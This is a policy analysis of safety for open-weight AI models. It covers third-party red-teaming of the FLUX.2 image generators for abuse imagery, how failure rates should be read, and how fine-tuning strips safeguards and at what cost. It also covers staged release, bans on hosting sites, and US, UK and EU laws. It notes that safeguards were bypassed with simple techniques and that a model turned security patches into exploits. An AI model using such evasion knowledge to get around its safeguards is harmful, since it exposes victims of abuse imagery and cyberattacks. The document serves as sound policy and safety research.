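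Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the New York Times after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. According to Newser, she urged Congress to hold hearings immediately and start work on a safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports the change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour would remove an obstacle for companies that want to test, but it would not require other companies to test.

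An appeals court ruling from August 2026 gives testers little legal protection. The Seventh Circuit held that the US Constitution protects home possession of AI-generated CSAM that does not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. But the defendant still faced charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images, according to the court's opinion, Lee's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). A company's testers would also be producing images, probably outside the home.

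In the European Union, a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise the production of child sexual abuse material, which it defines to include realistic images as well as recordings of real abuse. The directive allows countries to exempt work with a scientific or similar purpose, so a tester's legal position depends on national law. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that explicitly covers AI-made material.

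### Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2

Despite these difficulties, one developer of open-weight image generators, Black Forest Labs, has published results from tests for both CSAM and AI-generated intimate imagery. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) covers the five models in the company's FLUX.2 family. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters. The other four, the [klein] models, have 4 to 9 billion and are meant to run on people's own computers.

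The company filtered nude and pornographic images out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress abusive output, whether a user types a description or uploads a picture to alter. It supplies filters with the weights, and the licences on its most capable open-weight models require people to run those filters. After release, it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests to the websites and businesses responsible.

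Before each release, Cinder, an outside company, tried to make the models produce abusive images, using about 3,800 prompts in all. Some prompts were text only, and others included one or more images. Human reviewers classified an output as potential intimate imagery partly by whether it showed an undressed person who was still identifiable, and as potential CSAM by criteria based on the legal definitions. They also recorded how a model avoided producing a forbidden image, for instance by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture. The announcement does not describe the legal arrangements for this work.

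Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the FLUX.2 models and ran the same evaluation on popular open-weight generators from other companies. That comparison is relevant to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

The five models had fewer than a tenth as many failures as the other generators. The fine-tuning cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and the [klein] models had the fewest. Later tests suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining failures, but only where somebody runs it. Black Forest Labs says the results informed its decision to release the models.

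These are good results for the models as released, but their developer, Black Forest Labs, commissioned the testing from Cinder and chose what to publish. The developer's chart shows each model's failures relative to those of the worst model, so readers cannot tell whether "ten times fewer" means 3% instead of 30% or 0.1% instead of 1%. Some of the other generators accept only one kind of input, so Cinder ran only part of the test on them.

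The comparison may also have favoured FLUX.2 because Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings on early versions to improve its fine-tuning, whereas the other companies had no such chance to prepare. If the final round used the same or very similar prompts, FLUX.2 would do better on them than on new attacks. The announcement does not say whether the final prompts were new.

The most important gap, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges, is that the evaluation could not directly measure how the models respond to fine-tuning or adapters. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, but gives no test results to support this.

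Further fine-tuning could undo the 77% to 98% reduction in failures, because that reduction itself came from fine-tuning, and many safeguards of that kind have been undone this way. If someone returned a model to the state of the earlier version, failures would rise about fourfold where the reduction had been 77%, and fiftyfold where it had been 98%. A fiftyfold rise could wipe out a tenfold advantage over other generators. The filtering of the training data would still offer some protection, but the published figures do not show how much.

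### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the share of a set of prompts that produce a forbidden image. Suppose a developer doesn't want a generator to draw a certain soft-drink mascot. A tester runs the same 1,000 prompts once each on the old and new versions. The old version draws the mascot 50 times and the new version 5 times, so the failure rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%.

This shows that the new version is better at resisting these prompts. What it means for misuse depends partly on how long people keep trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the formula that Creţu and colleagues use for repeated queries gives these chances of getting at least one picture of the mascot:

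| Attempts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 92% |

Nearly all of the tenfold improvement remains for someone who gives up after five attempts, but someone who makes 500 attempts, which takes about 42 minutes at five seconds each, will probably succeed with either version.

Real attempts are not independent, though. The five successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness, and a person who finds it can use it repeatedly. If that person posts a working prompt online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100%.

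The failure rate also depends on the prompts. If the tester adds another 1,000 prompts so clumsy that they never work, the new version's failure rate halves to 0.25%, although the model hasn't changed. Failure rates from different sets of prompts are therefore not comparable, so Cinder's use of one set for several companies' models is a strength of the FLUX.2 tests.

If a generator had no failures in 3,800 attempts, a tester could be 95% confident only that its true failure rate was below about 1 in 1,270, and only for prompts like those in the test. People may make millions of attempts with a popular generator, so even a rate below that limit could produce many failures.

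The rate also doesn't measure how many people will be harmed, which depends on how many people try, which generator they choose and whether they alter it first. If a short round of fine-tuning made both versions draw the mascot in 60% of attempts, for example, the developer couldn't use the measured tenfold difference to predict what users of the altered copies can do.

### What other developers report

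Few developers publish even this much. For their study of misuse, Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video generators for measures against AI-generated intimate imagery. The table shows how many of the ten mention each measure.

| Measure | Families out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering or otherwise curating the training data | 4 |
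| Suppressing the capability after training | 1 |
| Testing the model for this risk | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Testing the model after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Mentioning such imagery in the licence | 5 |

All four descriptions of data curation are shorter than a paragraph. Nvidia's Cosmos is the only family whose report describes suppression after training. Developers describe no technical measure for six of the ten families, and for four of those six they rely on a mention in the licence.

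A developer may do more than it reports. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, from the developers of CogVideoX. They confirmed that they had filtered sexual material and tested the model, but did not say how much they had filtered. The researchers also read only English-language reports, and some of the developers work mainly in other languages. The table is therefore more reliable as evidence of how little outsiders can check than as a record of what developers do.

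Mithani found that few companies publicly discuss testing for CSAM, possibly because they fear legal consequences. But that fear should not stop a company from describing how it filtered its training data or released its model. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose little because those who disclose more attract more criticism than those who say nothing.

The law is also a poor excuse for the lack of tests after fine-tuning. A developer can fine-tune a generator on lawful images of consenting adults and measure how quickly its ability to make sexual pictures returns. GIFT reports a similar test on Stable Diffusion. Such a test would not measure how easily someone could make CSAM with the model, but it would show whether the developer's safeguard against sexual content survives the kind of fine-tuning people actually do.

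## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

After filtering, training and testing a model, its developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. Four premises make that decision hard:

1. Published weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match.
2. A developer cannot take published weights back or see what people do with them.
3. People can remove the safeguards built into the weights at modest cost.
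4. New models keep getting more capable, including at dangerous tasks.

If all four claims are true, publishing the weights could at some point do more harm than good, and a developer who misjudges that point cannot correct the mistake. Few people dispute that release is irreversible or that safeguards are weak. The main disagreements are about how large the benefits are and whether better models help defenders as much as attackers.

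### The case for publishing

Some research requires access to the weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned that refusal training is shallow, mainly affecting the first few tokens of an answer, only because they could study open-weight models directly. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that testers can rehearse attacks with the same tools real attackers would use. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

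People who run a model on their own machines can keep their data there and work without an internet connection. AISI notes that a business can rely on an open-weight model because its provider cannot change or withdraw it. This permanence is also the main danger of releasing the weights.

Thinking Machines also argues that without strong open-weight models, expertise in training and running AI would become concentrated in a few laboratories. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes what smaller groups can do with models they own. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither project needs a model that can break into a company's network, so these examples support publishing small, specialised models more than publishing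 the most capable ones. Price is a better argument for publishing the most capable models. Mozilla reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed-weight model on a general index and cost 60% as much.

Evidence of wider economic benefits is mostly indirect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of advanced open-weight models, so it inferred the benefits from research on open-source software and open science.

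Defence is the most disputed benefit. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

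An experiment from October supports Papadatos on speed. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The experiment tested only how such a model could help attackers, but developers could also use one to find flaws sooner.

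*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models whose hacking skills match or nearly match those of the best models available. OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it competes with the companies that publish such models, but the warning could still be right.

Tse and colleagues describe two further problems with losing control of a model. Users can remove the markers that identify AI-generated content, which makes fakes harder to spot. A flaw in a popular model also spreads to the products that other companies build on it, and a fix reaches each product only if its company installs it.

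### How far open-weight models trail closed-weight ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lagged behind closed-weight ones on 3 December, based on when a publicly available closed-weight model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed-weight model scored 368.

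These figures grow by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average over several months is steadier, and Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026.

The gap also depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single number because it hides which abilities open-weight models have.

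It is less clear that the gap is closing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as considerably narrower than before, and AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed-weight models have those months to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the filters. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models, but most defenders cannot use those.

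### The marginal-risk test

Many developers ask how much risk a release would add to the risk that already exists, which is called its marginal risk. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds a year with existing tools and would commit 103 if a developer released a new model. The model's marginal risk is three frauds a year. If they would commit 100 either way, the marginal risk is zero, however well the model explains fraud.

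OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines used it for Inkling. Black Forest Labs compared FLUX.2 with other companies' image generators before releasing it. An advantage of the test is that information anyone could find in a library doesn't count against a model.

How much risk a release adds depends on which models it is compared with. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the best closed-weight models and lighter ones for releases well below them. But someone whom a hosted service would block gains most from the best model that runs without the company's filters. A new open-weight model could trail the best closed-weight model by months and still give that person much more capability than they had before. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed-weight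 ones.

Test scores may also miss some of the risk a model adds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, although a model that is easier to fine-tune or run could add more risk than another with the same score. Thinking Machines says it also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can handle pictures and sound or is easy to customise.

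Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against "a moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models and presented no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed-weight ones, so even a careful test leaves a lot of uncertainty.

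### Small increases that add up

The objection to the marginal-risk test that OpenAI itself raised is that small increases accumulate. In the fraud example, the next developer starts from 103 frauds instead of 100. If every release adds 3%, the total after 24 releases is

$$100 \times 1.03^{24} \approx 203.$$

The number of frauds has doubled, although each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of only 3%. A model no more capable than its predecessors can also contribute to the increase if it is cheaper to run or easier to alter.

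Each decision is still reasonable for a developer acting alone. When the last developer decides, the other 23 models are already public, and withholding one more would prevent only about six frauds. Because every developer can reason this way, the test cannot control the total number of frauds, which depends on what all of them do.

Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well, meaning the total danger once the model is public. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether accumulated gains in capability should change the threshold for release. Developers could also keep the original baseline. By the tenth release, a developer would report about 4 extra frauds if it compared its model with the newest competitor, but 34 if it compared it with the original baseline.

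The example also assumes that nobody improves their defences. Banks might learn to detect the new frauds so well that total fraud falls even as the models improve. Tse and colleagues therefore let the danger threshold depend on how well society can withstand harm. This is sensible, but a developer could easily abuse it by assuming that defences will improve after the release. The framework has no formula for this and relies on overall judgment.

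### When an unsafe model is already available

For AI-generated intimate imagery, Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that restraint is pointless once one unsafe model is public. People who make this argument say that anyone who wants to misuse AI can download that model, so safeguards on other models only inconvenience honest users.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that people do not always look for the most harmful tool. Some give up if they have to search for it, learn to use it or alter it first. They cite research on removing links to pirated material, and a study in which merely moving pirate sites down the search results shifted users towards legal ones. Safeguards can also prevent accidental harm, keep abusive tools from becoming ordinary consumer products, and let the law target people who deliberately remove a protection.

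The first widely available models also shape what users expect and what developers build next. Kamachee and colleagues fear that the availability argument gives companies an excuse for a race to the bottom.

Stable Diffusion 2 is an awkward example for those who favor restraint, because people who disliked its filter could stay with version 1. Restraint matters more when a new model can do something that existing unsafe models cannot. For example, Stable Diffusion 1 could not make convincing video, so the first developers of good video generators could choose whether to make abusive video easy to produce.

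The argument that a capability is already available elsewhere claims that releasing the weights adds no risk, and this claim needs evidence like any other risk estimate. It may be nearly true of another ordinary image generator, but it is much less plausible for a model with a new ability. The counterargument that friction deters misuse is also weaker for biology, where a few determined people matter more than many casual ones.

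### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can widen access in stages and learn from each one before taking a risky or irreversible step. Thinking Machines and Kamachee et al. describe similar sequences that start with access through a hosted service and, if the earlier stages go well, end with published weights.

Trusted testers and defenders get access first. Thinking Machines compares this step to security researchers privately telling a company about a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic did something similar when it gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences. The comparison with disclosing a flaw is imperfect because a company can finish repairing one known flaw, but a capable model can keep finding new ones.

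The developer then opens the hosted service to the public and monitors how people use it. Next, the developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model on their own data without receiving the weights. Defenders can use this to build their own tools. The winning team in a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Fine-tuning also allows more misuse, but the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off. Separately, the developer could let vetted safety researchers examine the weights, or publish only some of the model's layers and run the rest itself.

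Neither source sets out the evidence that should permit each step, but the purpose of the stages suggests the following conditions.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What should permit the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted testers | What the model can do, including after expert fine-tuning | Results below a danger limit fixed in advance, and time for defenders to repair what they found |
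| Hosted use | What the public tries to do with the model | Little serious misuse, counting the attempts that filters blocked |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers alter the model and how quickly its safeguards fail | Altered versions that stay below the danger limit, and defences that no longer depend on the company's controls |
| Published weights | Only what users and investigators reveal | No further step, and no way back |

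Blocked requests to a hosted model help forecast misuse of its published weights, because the service's filters will not protect downloaded copies. If the service receives 1,000 dangerous requests and blocks 990, the better forecast for the weights is 1,000 harmful answers rather than 10, plus any from requests people make only when they are not monitored. A period of hosted fine-tuning with little misuse is also weak evidence that release would be safe, since someone planning a crime has good reason to wait for the weights.

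Thinking Machines wants each step toward release to depend on evidence, with no guarantee that the weights will ever be released. But it doesn't specify what evidence would justify a step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what change should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without these answers, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has followed its own policy. Thinking Machines plans to publish a more detailed framework.

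Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how short a staged release can be. The company announced the model on 14 August and gave selected security partners access while it withheld the weights. It published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the ExploitBench hacking test, up from 24.4 for the previous model. According to Axios, the company said these abilities had developed faster than expected, although it had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws.

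Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as an example of staged release. The partners had a two-week head start, but most organisations take longer than that to repair their systems. The extra work also did not make the safeguards durable, since Anthropic's researchers later bypassed them with simple techniques in most of their tests.

The longer the delay, the more the developer loses. With a gap of only a few months, a company that spends half a year on hosted stages may publish a model that its competitors have already overtaken. That would lower the model's marginal risk but also remove much of the reason to publish it. Kamachee and colleagues add that staged release is harder for academics and small companies, which may lack the resources to run a hosted service.

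### Tiers instead of stages

*Beyond the Binary* (July 2025, republished February 2026) proposes sorting models into access tiers. Unlike staged release, which moves a model through several kinds of access, this approach could keep a model in one tier permanently. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models fully open. For models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, they suggest letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases restrict access to patient data. Other researchers could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

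Özcan and colleagues would also give outsiders more say than Thinking Machines, which decides for itself when to widen access. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology, so that one company cannot freely publish what another considers too dangerous. But like Thinking Machines, they do not say where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest question.

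Restricted downloads are also fragile. If 500 researchers hold copies and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

One leak of the weights could make the model available to everyone, so a sandbox is safer for highly dangerous models, though less useful for research that requires the weights.

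Tse and colleagues combine risk tiers with staged release. A model in their green zone can go straight to full release, one in the yellow zone needs restricted or staged access, and one in the red zone stays unpublished until a new evaluation. To place a model in the green zone, the developer must judge that even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk, so the decision depends heavily on how durable the safeguards are.

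### How long a safeguard has to last

A safeguard that delays misuse for a few years could be worth having if defenders use the time well. Suppose a developer wants the cost of undoing it to stay above $10,000 for three years. If that cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the cost today must be at least

$$C = \$10{,}000 \times r^3.$$

One published calculation takes $r$ to be 4.2. It assumes that each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold, and the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing (3 × 1.4 = 4.2). With that value, the safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 to undo today. Estimates for undoing the filtering in the 7-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models range from about $50 to $200, so the cost would have to rise at least 3,700-fold.

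The rate of 4.2 is doubtful because it describes the cost of training a new model to a given standard, and some of the savings come from better designs that do not help someone altering an old model. If only hardware improves, $r$ is 1.4 and the required cost today is about $27,000. A safeguard that costs $740,000 to undo would then last almost 13 years instead of three. On the other hand, a new attack can suddenly lower the cost. Rosati and colleagues made relearning noticeably faster just by rescaling some of a model's weights.

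The calculation also includes only computing costs. An attacker who had to assemble a text dataset like the one used in *Deep Ignorance* would spend well over $10,000 on that alone, though one who wanted to retrain a protein model could use public data. AI agents are making the technical work easier.

A $10,000 cost to alter the model would stop most teenagers, but perhaps not someone already paying for laboratory equipment. If one person pays it and shares the altered model with 10,000 others, the cost per user is about a dollar.

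The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much protection a safeguard can give, because nobody would spend more than that on undoing it. At the faster rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $10,000 in about five years, so even a perfect safeguard would only delay misuse.

The biggest unknown is how the cost changes with model size. If larger models need the same number of fine-tuning steps, the cost grows in proportion to size, and $200 for 7 billion parameters becomes $20,000 for 700 billion. The cost would then stay above $10,000 for about six months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. For it to stay above $10,000 for three years at the faster rate, it would have to grow roughly as the 1.8th power of size.

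When the calculation appeared, its author knew of no measurements of this relationship. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published some for protein models. Their results are encouraging because the resources needed to restore the filtered ability grew faster than model size. But their largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and the trend was less favourable in Rathi and Radford's language models. A developer releasing a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would have to extrapolate a long way from either result.

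## Restrictions after release: hosting sites, licences and law

Once developers publish a model's weights, they depend on others to limit misuse. Hosting sites can refuse altered models, payment firms can stop serving those sites, and governments can outlaw certain images, tools or releases. These measures can make harmful models harder to find and riskier to use or sell, but they cannot delete the copies on people's computers.

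### One site's ban on models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable altered image generators that depict particular people. Most were on a single hosting site, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for intimate imagery. The generators broke the hosting sites' own terms, which the sites had not enforced.

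In May 2025, the site hosting most of these models banned any model designed to recreate a real person's likeness. 404 Media reported that the site blamed pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Its card payment processor stopped serving it on 23 May, according to LA Weekly.

404 Media found that users had begun organising an archive before the ban was announced, and that the site then gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to another large hosting site, whose policy also forbade sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed there for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

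Other users moved to a smaller site. By July that site had also restricted sexual models and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The site called the restriction temporary.

If the ban covered roughly the 35,000 models counted, users re-uploaded about one in seven of them to the large site. That suggests the ban made many models harder to find, but nobody has counted how many moved elsewhere or survive only on private computers. Advance notice also weakened the ban.

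### Why removal from one site is not enough

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied eight hosting sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. This definition is broad, and about three-quarters of the models were for sexual content or nudity, much of it probably lawful. 38% infringed intellectual property. The total included only 935 models for depicting real people and 1,105 for sexual content involving minors. Comparing the 935 with the earlier 35,000 would not measure the effect of the ban, because the study found its models through a limited set of search terms.

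About 41% of the models were also available on another of the sites studied, so a public copy remains if only one site removes the model. For the other 59%, removal by one site could take down the only copy on those sites, so moderation by a single site can still be useful.

An archive with no content policy keeps many models available after their original site has banned them. Of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found there, 997 (12%) had been banned. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) gives a much higher figure for models that people in one online community recommended to each other. Nearly all of the community's 1,451 sexual models were shared through an archive, and the original site had deleted 63% of those at least once. The figures probably differ because the second sample consists of models people recommended, and people have more reason to share an archive link when the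 original is gone.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that sites should focus on preventing harmful models from being published. Wang and colleagues want sites to share information about the models they remove. Sites could do this with hashes, as they do for known abuse images, but a hash identifies only exact copies. The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so the companies that store them could still act.

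Relying on victims to complain protects them poorly. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, describe a notice that one site put on some requests for models of real people. The notice allowed only non-sexual, non-commercial use and let the person depicted ask the site to remove the request. But someone who has never heard of the site is unlikely to find the request.

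Payment firms can put pressure on several sites at once, and in 2025 they got two sites to change their policies within about two months. They also have some leverage over people who alter models for money. Wang and colleagues found one group that had promoted its services through 668 models and completed 914 commissions. But sites can switch to cryptocurrency, and pressure from payment firms also affects lawful material. The smaller of the two sites restricted pornography in general, not just images of people who had not consented.

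### Licences, filters and provenance marks

A licence can forbid intimate imagery, but to enforce it the developer has to find out who broke it. Kamachee and colleagues' data on video generators show no clear relationship between licences and use. The model family with the most results in the sexual forums, about 46%, has a licence with two sections forbidding non-consensual intimate imagery, while the family with the next most, 40%, has a licence that doesn't mention it. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted all sexual content, including content that the licences may allow.

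Licences are more useful against businesses than against individuals. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering 3,930 of the harmful models through hosted services. Such a company has customers, a bank account and usually an address, so a developer can send it a takedown request or sue it. Someone at home can leave out the filters supplied with the weights without anyone knowing, but a business that does so breaks its licence if the licence requires them.

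Provenance marks are signals in a file that identify it as AI-generated. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their output. The requirement covers text, sound, images and video, and systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

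Marks on generated images can help a social network label pictures or an investigator sort fakes from photographs of real abuse. They do little for a victim whose classmates have already seen a fake and may not care that it is fake. They are also less reliable for open-weight models because users can remove them, so an unmarked picture could be a photograph or the output of an altered model.

### What the laws regulate

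These are the main rules as of early December 2026. Most rules that target particular harms concern images, probably because an abusive image is itself illegal, while most answers about biology or computer security are legal.

| Rule | What it regulates | Models mainly affected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Published intimate images | Image and video generators | In force since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
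| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Models made or adapted to produce CSAM | Image generators | Passed in 2026 |
| EU ban on AI for intimate imagery and CSAM | AI systems, including general ones without adequate safeguards | Image, video and audio generators | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU marking duty | AI-generated output | Both kinds | Applies to older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers without reasonable safeguards | Image generators | Signed 17 April 2025 |
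| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers | Mostly language models | Apply since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US voluntary review | Powerful models | Mostly language models, apparently only closed-weight ones | Operating by August 2026 |

### Laws on images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Its chairman reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, and victims can use a website to report platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

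The removal duty covers images and videos but not the models that make them. A platform can delete a fake picture on time while the model that produced it stays online elsewhere, where people can use it to make another that isn't an identical copy.

The best available study of the Act's effect is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a major site for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. To estimate what would have happened without these events, the study compared each forum's deepfake section with a combination of its other sexual sections, chosen because their combined activity had closely matched the deepfake section's before April.

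On one forum, the deepfake section then received 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more new contributors. A board where people ask others to make images received about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images of someone. The third forum had 103 more posts a week in its AI section, but no significant change in its sections for fakes and celebrities.

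The researchers conclude that the Act and the closure together moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their results show that activity on these forums did not collapse, but are weaker evidence that the law had no effect. Some of the closed site's users would have moved to the three surviving forums, so activity there could rise even if the total fell. Image generators were also improving and spreading, which would increase posts about AI fakes but not posts in ordinary sections. On the first forum, the rise began before the House vote. The data end eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they contain no evidence about the effect of the 48-hour rule.

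The study also covers the period when the hosting site's ban on models of real people took effect. Any reduction the ban caused in the supply of fakes was too small to show up on these forums.

### Laws on tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of possessing a model made or adapted to produce CSAM. Once it applies, prosecutors will be able to charge someone for having such a model without proving that they made any images with it. The offence does not cover an ordinary image generator merely because someone could misuse it, which protects lawful users but leaves out the base models that people adapt.

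The European Union goes further with two prohibitions added to the AI Act by Regulation 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. These ban selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes CSAM. The CSAM ban allows a defence under national law for people who have a right to do such work, which could matter to authorised testers.

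Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban covers systems intended for these purposes and also some general systems. A general system is prohibited if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from its prohibitions. Filtering, suppression and testing may therefore affect whether a developer can lawfully release an image generator in the EU. It is less clear how the ban applies when a developer publishes a well-protected model and someone else removes the protection. The modified version seems clearly prohibited, but a regulator could argue that the original developer should have foreseen the modification.

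Breaching the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but enforcement has started slowly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that most of the biggest "nudifier" sites, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, were still accessible in at least two EU countries on 2 December. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites remained online. Together the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to be offline was governed by Estonian law.

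One day is too short to judge the ban, but not all national authorities were ready for it. Austria's Green party complained that the country had not yet named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Like payment firms, these companies are easier for regulators to reach than a site run from outside the EU.

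### Laws on developers

Arkansas's Act 827 lets the state's Attorney General sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make unlawful deepfakes, if the developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place" (Arkansas legislature, 2025). The image must have come substantially from a generator that works from prompts.

The outcome of such a case would depend on what counts as reasonable for an open-weight model. A court could accept a filter that users can switch off, because most hosted services also rely on filters. Or it could decide that a safeguard anyone can remove in minutes does not count, and expect the developer to filter the training data and test the model after fine-tuning. A developer who had done both and published the results would be in a much stronger position than one who reported no technical measures. Kamachee and colleagues found no reported technical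 measures for most of the video-model families they studied.

In 2026 the Utah Legislature passed a bill that makes services liable for generating or distributing fake intimate images without verified consent, but protects services that adopt reasonable safeguards. This gives companies a reason to invest in safety. However, the bill uses the term "generation services", which fits a hosted generator better than a file of weights.

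The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These are mainly large language models, and potentially some image generators. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from most of the documentation if the weights are public and the licence lets people use, change and share the model. Nvidia's new image generator would probably not qualify for this exemption because its licence allows only research use.

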